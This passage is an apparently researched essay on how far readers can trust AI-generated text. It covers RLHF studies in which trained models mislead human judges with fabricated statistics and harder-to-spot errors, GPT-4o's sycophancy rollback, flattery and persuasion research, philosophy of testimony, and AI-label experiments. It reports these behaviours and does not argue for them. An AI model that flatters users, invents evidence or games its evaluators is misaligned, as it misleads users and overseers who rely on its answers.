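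*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers harder to detect. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a computer program was correct and could run it. Participants did not know whether they were judging the model before or after training.

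The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, with an automatic scorer based either on people's general preferences between chatbot answers or on people's judgements of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model when its programs passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points with the general-preference scorer, 6.0 with the argument scorer and 14.3 for the programming model, but the models barely became more accurate.

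| Task and scorer | Judges' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers that judges accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The judges used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so they were not being lazy. But the trained model's wrong answers lacked many of the usual signs of error. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and their faulty claims about cause and effect were subtler. Both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. One judge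 agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The trained model's incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote.

It is less clear whether ordinary training caused this. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may explain much of the result. During training, the question-answering model saw only the beginning of each passage, which almost 90% of the time did not contain enough information to answer the question. The scorer never saw the passage, so it could only reward arguments for sounding convincing. When they used a newer model, gave both the model and the scorer the whole passage, and asked for the reasoning before the answer, training raised accuracy to over 70%. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the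 test with human judges.

Wen and colleagues replied that real judges often lack time to check a long document, so a scorer without the passage imitates them fairly. This reasonably describes some judges, but it doesn't explain why the model should also be missing most of the passage. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often normal training makes models misleading, but it is better evidence about readers. It shows that people trying to find the truth, and paid more for finding it, accept more wrong answers when those answers are more persuasive.

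The evidence that approval rewards flattery is stronger. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had started to train partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

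*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that the 11 models tested endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers higher in quality and trusted the flattering model more.

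This result is especially worrying for judgements of wisdom. Wise advice about a quarrel usually takes the other person's point of view seriously, and the participants preferred advice that did this less. Some of them may have been in the right, so their preference wasn't necessarily a mistake. But belief bias also favours an answer that agrees with the reader.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Text can persuade readers without flattering them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This does not show that the systems misled anyone, since true claims and good reasons also persuade. A reader needs to know whether text can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

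*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) found that training and prompting methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. In its experiments, 19 models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people about political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructing it how to persuade did so by up to 27%.

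The successful methods worked largely by filling the conversation with facts and evidence. Careful readers rightly prefer an argument with evidence to one without it, but someone who reads 20 specific claims about immigration in a few minutes probably can't check whether they are true. The fabricated statistics in the question-answering experiment relied on the same preference for evidence.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. They argue that communication would not stay beneficial without these mechanisms, because people depend on it so heavily and others can mislead them by accident or on purpose. People use this kind of vigilance when they doubt a salesman or ask a friend how she knows something.

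AI-generated text lacks many of the cues people use to judge what others tell them. A friend who is guessing may hesitate, and a customer knows that a salesman earns a commission. A language model can state a guess and a well-established fact in the same tone. Readers can still notice when a claim contradicts something they know, but this helps least on subjects that are new to them, which are often the ones they ask a chatbot about.

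### Indifference to truth

Some philosophers think the problem lies in what language models are, not just in how developers score them. Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who wants people to believe something false. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that language models produce bullshit in this sense. They object to calling a model's errors "hallucinations", because the word suggests that the model normally perceives the world and has misperceived it. A model produces its true and false sentences in the same way, by selecting likely words.

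In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit only requires a lack of concern for the truth, while hard bullshit also requires an attempt to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Whether it produces the hard kind depends on whether we can say that it has intentions.

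One objection is that only something that could care about truth can be indifferent to it, so it is odd to accuse a machine of indifference. Defining soft bullshit as a simple lack of concern for truth avoids this objection but weakens the charge. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, yet people sensibly rely on it because its readings depend on the temperature. Readers of AI-generated text similarly need to know how closely its claims match the facts, and knowing that the system lacks concern for truth doesn't answer that question.

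Developers can strengthen this connection by rewarding answers that pass a check, without making a model care about anything. The reply works less well for essays and moral advice, because such checks are mostly unavailable for them. The complaint about indifference is therefore strongest where readers also find it hardest to check what they read.

Landes (*Learning from AI's Bullshit*, 2025) accepts that language models are bullshitters and asks whether people can learn from them anyway. He points out that we can sometimes learn from a liar. If a friend always understates how much he sleeps and claims to have slept three hours, we can infer that he slept longer. But if he doesn't know how long he slept and just picks a low number, we learn nothing about his sleep.

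But bullshit can lead us to look at something for ourselves. Landes imagines standing in front of Monet's paintings of haystacks, bored and embarrassed about it. To sound clever, he remarks that the village in the background shows both stasis and change. His companion studies the village, decides that this is true, and still believes it after Landes confesses that he made it up. She can judge the remark for herself because the painting is within her "epistemic reach", meaning that she can find out the truth if she makes the effort. Landes concludes that we can use language models responsibly for things we can check, such as computer code, which we can run, and moral arguments, which we can test with our own reasoning.

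This is a more careful version of Fire Ologist's view, because under it, people shouldn't take a model's word for anything. It also explains how a text can be valuable to a reader even if nothing in it deserves trust. But in the Monet example, the remark about stasis and change is vague enough that a willing viewer could find support for it in many paintings. Landes's companion checked the remark, but her check was very unlikely to show it was wrong. If Landes had said the village shows loneliness and belonging, she might have confirmed that too.

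Landes also recalls asking GPT-4o about some moral dilemmas for a research project. Its advice on one was so incisive that he said "oh" aloud and was no longer uncertain about the right thing to do. The advice may well have been good, but a persuasive answer that overlooked something important could have produced the same reaction. Faulty code will often produce an error or an obviously incorrect result when it is run, whereas a reader who misses a flaw in a moral argument may simply feel convinced.

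## Does it matter who or what wrote an argument?

Suppose a reader finds an argument convincing and then learns that a language model wrote it. The words have not changed, so it can seem irrational for the reader's opinion to change. In *How to use AI effectively to do philosophy*, a thread on The Philosophy Forum, Banno (2025) claimed that anyone who rejects an argument because AI generated it commits the ad hominem fallacy of attacking the arguer instead of the argument.

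"Genetic fallacy" is a better name for the mistake, since a language model may not be a person. The fallacy is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are an unreliable source of chemical knowledge, but benzene does have a ring structure, and chemists accept this because of the evidence.

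Kenny Easwaran defended a similar view of philosophy in a comment on Daily Nous' *AI As History of Philosophy Tool*. Another commenter, Will Roberts, had argued that a model which predicts words and isn't concerned with understanding a philosopher's arguments can't give anyone good reason to be confident in its answers about them. Easwaran replied that a good objection is good whether it comes from someone who cares, a language model or a 1960s random sentence generator. In his view, philosophers draw attention to arguments that readers can evaluate, rather than asking them to accept conclusions on authority, and nearly everyone is better at evaluating arguments than at coming up with them.

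Roberts and Easwaran could both be right, because Roberts was talking about how confident a reader should be in an answer, while Easwaran was talking about whether an objection is good. A coin toss can give the right answer to a yes-or-no question, but the toss alone gives no reason to believe that answer.

The charge of fallacy applies to "AI wrote this, so it is unsound", but not to "Most unsolicited AI texts I have read were poor, and AI wrote this one, so it is probably poor". The second is an inductive argument, which can be strong until the reader learns more about the text. Fire Ologist, another participant in Banno's thread, gave examples that show the difference. It doesn't matter whether AI or a philosopher writes "2+2=4", but if someone gives us an answer to 3.14386 × 4.444, we want to know whether it came from a calculator or a third-grader. Most people can't tell whether that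 answer is right without doing the multiplication, so knowing its source is useful.

### Evidence about evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, who co-wrote the trolley studies on philosophers, argued for considering authorship in a 2026 blog post that Daily Nous quotes at length. He was explaining why he doesn't want AI-written emails about philosophy and why philosophy journals should reject AI-written submissions. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he thinks an expert's authorship is some evidence that a text is worth thinking about. He calls this evidence about evidence, because it bears on how good the reasons in the text are likely to be. Publication in a demanding journal is the same kind of evidence, since it shows that several experts thought highly of the paper.

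Schwitzgebel's first reason is that readers have limited time and attention, and even experts struggle with nuances just outside their specialism. Readers therefore have to decide what to read, how far to trust an author's details and when to look up a source. Knowing who wrote the text helps with all these decisions.

He also thinks an expert's choice of words reflects distinctions the expert may not be aware of making. For example, a legal philosopher might write that a defendant "had no reason to believe" the gun was loaded, while a language model might write "did not believe". Both sound natural, but only the first rules out carelessness. A reader from another field could absorb the wrong version without noticing.

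Schwitzgebel considers a person's approval of AI-generated text weaker evidence than their authorship, even if they read it carefully and agree with every word. He argues that agreeing with a text while reading it is very different from producing one. Readers easily let a roughly suitable word stand once it is on the page, and they can't check a text against sensitivities they don't know they have.

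His point about attention depends only on experts' texts being better on average. His point about wording is more speculative, and the passages that Daily Nous quotes include no experimental evidence for it. In his own study of imitations of Daniel Dennett, experts on Dennett identified the real answers only about half the time, so they often missed any subtle signals in Dennett's wording. But those answers were short, and wording may influence readers even when they can't tell who wrote it.

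Schwitzgebel also assumes that human experts think better than language models, though one commenter thought this could be challenged. Even if the assumption is true of current models, it may not be true of later ones.

Patrick Lin, another philosopher, offers a more practical argument in the comments. Many people already have more worthwhile things to read than they can manage, he says, so one reasonable way to narrow the list is to skip anything written with AI. He doesn't claim that AI-assisted posts are bad or wrong. He also worries that AI makes it very easy to use the Gish gallop, a debating tactic in which someone makes so many weak points that an opponent can't answer them all.

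Readers who follow Lin's rule will miss some good texts. They lose little if there are more good human-written texts than they could ever read, and if those are at least as good on average as the ones they miss. But the rule only justifies leaving a paper unread. Someone who skips an argument because AI wrote it hasn't answered it, so they shouldn't claim that it fails.

### Two objections

Dale Miller agrees that authorship is useful evidence of quality when he finds an unpublished paper online. But if the journal *Ethics* has published the paper, he thinks publication is such strong evidence that it no longer matters much whether a human wrote it. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that published papers vary dramatically in quality, even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic more deeply than any reviewer. Miller accepted that he too would prefer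 a paper by a philosopher he respects. He was less sure that he should prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI if the same journal had published both.

The NeurIPS experiments, in which each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, support Grumpy Logician's first point. Publication doesn't even guarantee that a paper's sources exist. The Prindle Institute (2026) describes a published philosophy article that attracted no suspicion until March 2026, when one critic, Arandjelović, argued that it contained fabricated citations and showed clear signs of AI involvement. If the accusations are correct, whoever approved the article missed errors they could have found by looking up the references.

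Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel that an expert's wording is valuable, but he doesn't think journals should therefore require human authorship, because nobody can publicly verify who wrote a text. Editors can prove plagiarism by finding the original, but AI-generated text has no original to find. He expects the requirement to depend on authors' promises and reviewers' hunches, which would favour people whom editors already trust or who know how to write in a way that a particular group considers human. Peer review would then become less anonymous.

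This is mainly an objection to a rule. Readers can use uncertain evidence about authorship without proof, just as people consider how honest a stranger seems when deciding whether to believe them. The objection may also become less serious as detection improves. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, judges that the best detectors now seem fairly reliable, although estimates such as his 12% depend on the detector and the threshold chosen. A detector still can't show how much thought a person put into a text. Whether journals can enforce disclosure is a separate question.

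### How much should origin count?

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how Easwaran and Schwitzgebel can both be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of expert-written texts are sound, compared with 10% of unsolicited AI texts. A reader who checks each text by going through its argument accepts 90% of the sound texts, but also 30% of the unsound ones.

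Of 100 expert-written texts, 40 are sound and 60 are unsound. The reader passes 36 of the sound texts and 18 of the unsound ones, so 36 of the 54 texts that pass, or 67%, are sound. Of 100 AI-written texts, 10 are sound and 90 are unsound. The reader passes 9 of the sound texts and 27 of the unsound ones, so only 9 of the 36 texts that pass, or 25%, are sound. The reader has applied the same standard to both groups, passing 90% of sound texts and 30% of unsound ones, but a text that passes is probably sound if an expert wrote it and probably unsound if AI did.

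More generally, let p be the proportion of texts from a source that are sound, s the chance that a sound text passes and u the chance that an unsound one does. The probability that a text which passes is sound is

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)u).

If the check never passes an unsound text, u is zero and the formula becomes ps ÷ ps, which is 1 regardless of the source. The table shows how much the source matters with worse checks, and includes a hypothetical future in which 60% of AI texts are sound.

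| Reader's check | Expert-written texts (40% sound) | Unsolicited AI texts (10% sound) | Better AI texts (60% sound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Passes 90% of sound and 30% of unsound texts | 67% | 25% | 82% |
| Passes 90% of sound and 2% of unsound texts | 97% | 83% | 99% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Easwaran's position is correct when the check is perfect and almost correct when it is very good. Mathematics sometimes provides such checks. Matthew Braham, another commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument, cited a report that the mathematician Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is an 87-year-old claim about when certain systems of polynomials can be reversed. Mathematicians began checking the counterexample. Because an explicit counterexample consists of formulas that anyone can test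 with algebra, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI found it.

Lin replied that philosophy rarely allows this kind of check. Braham thought it sometimes does, for example when someone claims that two principles are equivalent or that a position amounts to the one it was meant to avoid. They can both be right, because a reader may be able to check one step of an essay almost perfectly and another hardly at all.

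Many readers' checks are much worse than the first one in the table. When conclusions were believable, students in the third belief-bias experiment accepted 91% of valid arguments and 67% of invalid ones. If a reader judged texts only that well, passing the check would raise the chance that a text was sound from 40% to about 48% if an expert wrote it, and from 10% to about 13% if an AI did. After such a poor check, the reader's opinion should depend mostly on the source.

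The table also assumes that the reader catches the same proportion of errors in both kinds of text. If training on approval has made a model's mistakes harder to notice, so that half of its unsound texts pass instead of 30%, an AI text that passes has only a 17% chance of being sound. People may react to a label much more or much less strongly than the evidence justifies, so researchers have tested their reactions in experiments.

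The same formula applies to Miller's objection if we treat a journal's review as a check. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a journal accepts 45% of sound papers and 5% of unsound ones. An accepted paper is then 86% likely to be sound if it comes from the expert group, but only 50% likely if it comes from the AI group. Origin therefore matters less after publication, but it still matters. If only 15% of papers by unknown humans are sound, an accepted one is 61% likely to be sound, which is not far from the 50% for an AI paper. Miller's doubt about papers by unknown authors is therefore reasonable.

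Journals have a good reason to hide authors' names from reviewers, even though names are evidence of a paper's quality. If reviewers approve a paper partly because its author is famous, a reader who trusts it both because it was published and because its author is famous counts that fame twice. Anonymous review gives the reader separate evidence, which they can combine with what they know about the author.

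It isn't always obvious which group a text belongs to. In *Ravens and robots*, John Q (2026) warns that AI-generated "slop" threatens to overwhelm academic journals, but asks whether AI-generated text will always be slop. He is an experienced decision theorist and used OpenAI's Deep Research to write a paper about a paradox in which seeing a white shoe seems to confirm that all ravens are black. He proposed an objection involving a world with one raven and one shoe. According to the system's output, a more complicated version dated from the 1960s. Its vigorous defence of the usual view led him to refine his own, though its responses eventually agreed with him.

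The result was AI-generated text, but an expert had supplied the starting idea and argued about it, so a reader should not treat it like a paper that a stranger produced with a single instruction. Schwitzgebel could still object to the wording, but he would have less reason to doubt that anyone had thought about the argument.

Better AI systems could reverse the advantage of expert authorship. In the table's first check, a passing text is 82% likely to be sound if it comes from the better AI and 67% if it comes from an expert. If 40% of AI texts were sound, a text's origin would not be evidence of whether it is sound. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, reports that journals now receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, but expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research in future. If he is right and AI work improves enough, evidence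 about evidence will favour AI, and readers who still follow Lin's rule will skip the better texts.

### Arguments and testimony

Easwaran's claim that readers should evaluate arguments for themselves doesn't cover everything in an essay. An essay arguing that hospitals should limit nurses to three consecutive night shifts might include the claim that drug errors double on the fourth night and an anecdote: "On my fourth night I once read the same chart five times and still got the dose wrong." A reader can judge whether the conclusion follows from these claims. But a reader who believes the claims because the author makes them is relying on testimony.

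The sentence about the chart is a small piece of evidence if a nurse wrote it. If a language model generated it and no nurse supplied the story, the claim is false, because there was no fourth night and no chart. Here, who or what wrote the sentence affects more than the probability that the text is sound, because the word "my" has to refer to somebody. Even a perfect check of the reasoning would not reveal that the claim is false.

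In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT argues that the thinking behind a text matters even when another text is identical. On this view, readers care mainly about the mind behind the words, and text from language models had no such mind behind it as of 2025. This is convincing for the nurse's story, and for a eulogy, where mourners want to hear what a particular person felt. It is much less convincing for a proof, because whether each line follows from earlier ones doesn't depend on who wrote it.

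Ordinary testimony depends on several things about the speaker. A reader of the nurse's essay assumes that she was in a position to know what happened, that she is sincere, and that people could hold her accountable if she made it up. Sincerity isn't always necessary. Easwaran cites the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately. Her pupils can gain knowledge from her lessons even though she doesn't believe what she tells them, because it reliably matches what biologists have found.

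A chatbot might pass on facts in a similar way, so it could be a useful source even if it has no beliefs. Whether it can testify depends partly on what counts as testimony. On the related question of whether AI systems can assert anything, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that an entity can do so only if its outputs have the function of describing something and those it interacts with can penalise it. In their view, a model that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may allow a model to meet it, but that model would still fail the second.

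The second requirement reflects their view that assertion is a social practice with rules. A doctor who makes careless claims can lose patients, her colleagues' respect or her licence, but it is hard to see what a chatbot could lose in the same way. Retraining it after complaints may make its later answers more accurate, but this is more like repairing an instrument than holding a speaker responsible.

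Other philosophers are more willing to treat AI as a testifier. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* defends the idea and argues that Freiman's separate category of "quasi-testimony" is unnecessary. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, recommends treating AI as if it were a human testifier where appropriate, so that philosophers can ask what role it plays in spreading knowledge.

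Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects needs to know how often it is right about such questions, however this dispute is settled. That is hard to find out from the answer itself, and Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that the ways people decide whether to believe more familiar sources don't transfer easily to chatbots. For example, people often trust a doctor on one disease because she has been right about another, but a chatbot can be right about one and invent details about the other in the same conversation.

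A person can supply the missing accountability by presenting a model's words as their own. Butlin and Viebahn discuss AI systems that generate such proxy assertions for people. If a doctor signs a letter that AI drafted, her patient can hold her responsible for it. But her signature doesn't show how carefully she read the letter, so Schwitzgebel's worry about passive approval applies too. Alshanetsky, in *Where does human thinking end and AI begin?*, adds that accountability disappears when people can't tell whether a professional directed the work or merely wrote a few prompts.

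Banno's thread illustrates the difference between argument and testimony. Banno gave ChatGPT the opening post with the words "Look at this rubbish, by Fred". ChatGPT called the post philosophically shallow and argued that a text generator can't take part in a philosophical discussion, because nobody can challenge or persuade it. When Banno admitted to writing the post, ChatGPT praised it as strong and engaging.

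Both verdicts are close to worthless as testimony about the post's quality, since ChatGPT apparently based its opinion on how Banno asked. But that doesn't make the argument about text generators bad. A reader can still consider whether taking part in a discussion requires openness to persuasion, and whether a chatbot that changes its answer after an objection meets that condition.

### Trusting someone else's moral judgement

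Advice usually combines facts, predictions and a judgement about what to do. Many philosophers find it odd to accept the moral part on trust, even from a person. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) gives the example of someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. It is fine to trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems less acceptable to ask the friend whether eating meat is wrong, believe the answer without hearing any reasons, and act on it. Hills calls such unsupported moral claims pure moral testimony, and distinguishes them from advice that people assess critically before accepting.

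One possible explanation is that people with reliable moral judgement are hard to identify. Hills thinks this is only part of the answer, because we only need someone with the experience and judgement to be right about the question at hand, not about every moral question. Disagreement about ethics should also make us doubt our own views as much as other people's, so it doesn't explain why it seems important to think for ourselves.

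Her own explanation is that testimony can give people moral knowledge but usually not moral understanding, which consists of several abilities. Suppose that it is wrong to read your teenage daughter's diary because she is entitled to some privacy. To understand this, you have to accept both the conclusion and the reason, and be able to:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
- explain it in your own words;
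- work out from her right to privacy that reading the diary is wrong;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar but different case, such as one about her text messages;
- give the right reason when you know only that reading the diary is wrong;
- give the right reason in the similar case.

People develop these abilities through practice, so a friend can't pass them on just by saying "Don't read it". A parent who only follows this advice may not know what to do if the daughter goes missing and the diary might reveal where she is. Hills also connects understanding with moral worth. In her view, a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his action lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

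Julia Markovits disagrees, arguing that your doctor's advice to take a medicine gives you a good reason to take it, and that you can act rightly for that reason without understanding pharmacology. Hills answers that the doctor still has an expertise the patient lacks. By analogy, a person who follows moral advice blindly may act rightly but lacks the adviser's moral understanding.

Even if Hills is right about this, it may be sensible to defer. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to her earlier work, grants that testimony gives people at most knowledge rather than understanding, but argues that ignoring reliable testimony wouldn't give them understanding either. Hills herself thinks deferring is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but bad at recognising it except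 in the most blatant cases. Jones thinks that when women he knows tell him certain men are sexist, he should believe them even if he can't see why.

Peter has good grounds for trusting the women, because they notice things that he misses. A person who defers to a chatbot on a question needs similar grounds for thinking that its judgement on that question is better than their own. An answer that sounds wise or thoughtful is weak evidence of better judgement, especially if developers trained the chatbot on users' approval.

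None of these objections to pure moral testimony depends on the adviser being a machine. A chatbot can have an advantage over a friend who only says "Don't read it", because it will explain its answer for as long as the user wants. The user can put the explanation into their own words, try it on a slightly different case and look for an exception. If the explanation still holds, they have a reason of their own for the conclusion. But this only tests the moral reasoning, and the advice may still rest on a false account of what happened. After a family quarrel, for example, the chatbot usually gets only one side of the story.

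## What does an AI label do to readers' judgement?

A text's origin can be useful evidence of its quality, but readers may give that evidence too much or too little weight. To measure how much weight they give it, researchers show people the same text and change only the stated author. One group might read an article credited to a human expert, while another reads the same article labelled "AI-generated". If the researchers assign people to groups at random, and the average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

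This label effect measures whether people become harsher when they learn that AI wrote a text, not whether their judgement improves. A reader who marks every AI-generated text down by one point is no better than before at telling which ones are sound.

### Harsher or more discerning?

Suppose that readers judge 100 sound and 100 unsound AI-generated texts without labels, and accept 80 of the sound ones and 50 of the unsound ones. A second group, who see the same texts with AI labels, might accept 60 of the sound ones and 30 of the unsound ones. They reject 20 more unsound texts than the first group but also 20 more sound ones, so both groups reach 130 correct verdicts out of 200. In this example, the label makes readers harsher without improving their discrimination, which is their ability to rate sound texts above unsound ones.

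In another outcome, the readers who see labels accept 75 sound texts and 25 unsound ones. They accept five fewer sound texts but reject 25 more unsound ones, so correct verdicts rise to 150.

Psychologists measure discrimination with d-prime (d′). They assume that each text makes a stronger or weaker impression of soundness on the reader, who accepts it if the impression is above some threshold. Sound texts make a stronger impression on average, but impressions of both kinds vary, following two overlapping bell curves of the same width. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

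d′ = z(proportion of sound texts accepted) − z(proportion of unsound texts accepted).

Here z(p) is the point on a bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has a proportion p of the curve's area below it. Since z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.5) is 0, the readers without labels have a d′ of about 0.84. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0. Readers who become harsher raise their threshold, which doesn't change d′. Their d′ increases if they become more discerning, because they then see the two kinds of text as further apart.

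| Readers | Sound texts accepted (of 100) | Unsound texts accepted (of 100) | Correct verdicts (of 200) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 80 | 50 | 130 | 0.84 |
| Label makes them harsher | 60 | 30 | 130 | 0.78 |
| Label makes them more discerning | 75 | 25 | 150 | 1.35 |

An experiment can measure d′ only if it includes both good and bad texts. Many label experiments use one text, or several of similar quality, so they can show whether a label makes readers harsher but not whether it makes them better at telling good texts from bad.

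### News, policy arguments and stories

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment on 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses. Everyone read a news article about universal basic income. For half of them, it ended with a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated the article's accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less interested in the policy, but they supported it just as much.

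Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, measured persuasion directly by asking 1,601 Americans how much they supported a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that the author was an expert AI model and others that the author was a human policy expert, and did not tell the rest who the author was.

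The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support was 0.11 points higher with the AI label than with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96). The label could therefore have slightly weakened the messages, but it is very unlikely to have removed even a quarter of their effect. Readers who saw the AI label were persuaded 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The labels did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were.

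*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for labelling fiction as AI-written, even though many readers want a story to come from somebody's imagination. American participants read one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, credited to a made-up human writer called J. Taylor, to Claude, or to no one. The average ratings across creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend the story were 4.72, 4.52 and 4.37 out of 7, respectively. If the AI label had caused a penalty, the stories with no named author should have scored higher than those credited to Claude, but they scored lowest. None of these differences was statistically significant. With 254 participants, however, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects, so there may still be a small penalty.

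### Why the results differ

Readers may disagree about what "AI-generated" means. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments on news headlines with 4,976 American and British participants. In the second, they gave some people a definition of the label. The label made people sceptical if the definition said that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, but not if it said that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft. People who received no definition were sceptical too, which suggests they had assumed that AI produced the whole article.

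Familiarity with AI also seems to weaken the label's effect. Wang and colleagues first gave half of their participants a short, neutral introduction to generative AI. They expected the introduction to strengthen the effect, but it did the opposite. From their figures, the label appears to have lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.24 points without the introduction and 0.08 with it. Gallegos and colleagues recruited people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, who were probably more familiar with AI than the British public. Their label also described the AI as an expert. Either difference could help explain why they found no effect on perceived accuracy.

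Readers who see no label may still suspect that AI wrote a text. In a study by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of participants who saw no label thought AI had written the message, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. A label can have little effect on readers who have already guessed correctly.

Other readers miss the label. Todasco and Cesare recruited 300 people and excluded 43 who could not correctly recall the stated author a few minutes later, although nearly all of them had understood the story. Excluding them makes sense in an experiment about how people respond to a label, but even more readers would probably overlook it on a busy website. Inattention doesn't explain the result for policy messages, because 95% of the participants who saw the AI label believed AI was the author.

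A label also changes how much work readers think went into a text. Participants in the fiction experiment typically guessed that J. Taylor had spent 148 minutes on the story and that Claude had spent six. When no author was named, the typical guess was 75 minutes. People who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more, even among those who knew it was Claude's (a correlation of 0.37). Todasco and Cesare take this as support for an "effort heuristic", the habit of inferring quality from effort. But enjoying the story may instead have led people to assume it took longer to write. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to tell readers how long the writing took.

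Effort, like clear prose, is a weaker clue to quality when a model did the writing, because a model can produce a good page as quickly as a bad one. The time a person spent checking and revising the model's work would be a better clue, but the label "AI-generated" doesn't show it.

The responses of people with opposite attitudes to AI can cancel out in an average. In the fiction experiment, participants who felt negative about AI were more willing to recommend the story if they thought a person had written it. Those who felt positive showed no such preference. Altay and Gilardi describe a similar split in an older Dutch study by van der Kaa and Krahmer. Journalists rated computer-generated news articles higher when the label named a human author, while other Dutch participants tended to prefer the same articles when the label named a computer.

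### Trust in the person who used AI

Labels have larger and more consistent effects when readers are asked about the author instead of the text. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) collected ratings from 261 people in Japan. Each person read four texts from a set of 18 that included letters, diary entries, news reports and poems, and rated the author of each. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a given percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked for new ratings. In fact, GPT-4o had written all of the texts, apart from minor corrections, and the percentages and highlighting were random.

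As the stated percentage of AI contribution rose, readers found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. Trust and liking fell more for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital, than for factual descriptions, but perceived competence fell less. One participant doubted the sincerity of an apology after hearing that AI had contributed 10% of it. Readers who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use.

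Because the same people rated each author right before and after the announcement, some may have guessed that the researchers expected a change, which could exaggerate the effect. Such guesses are less likely to explain why people minded AI more in a letter to a friend than in an encyclopedia entry.

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) studies trust in people who admit to using AI. According to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*, trust fell significantly in all 13 experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants. The tasks included communication, data analysis and art, and the people admitting to AI use included supervisors, subordinates and professors. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to people seeing AI use as less legitimate, or less proper. Neither rewording the admission nor making disclosure compulsory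 prevented the loss. It was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear.

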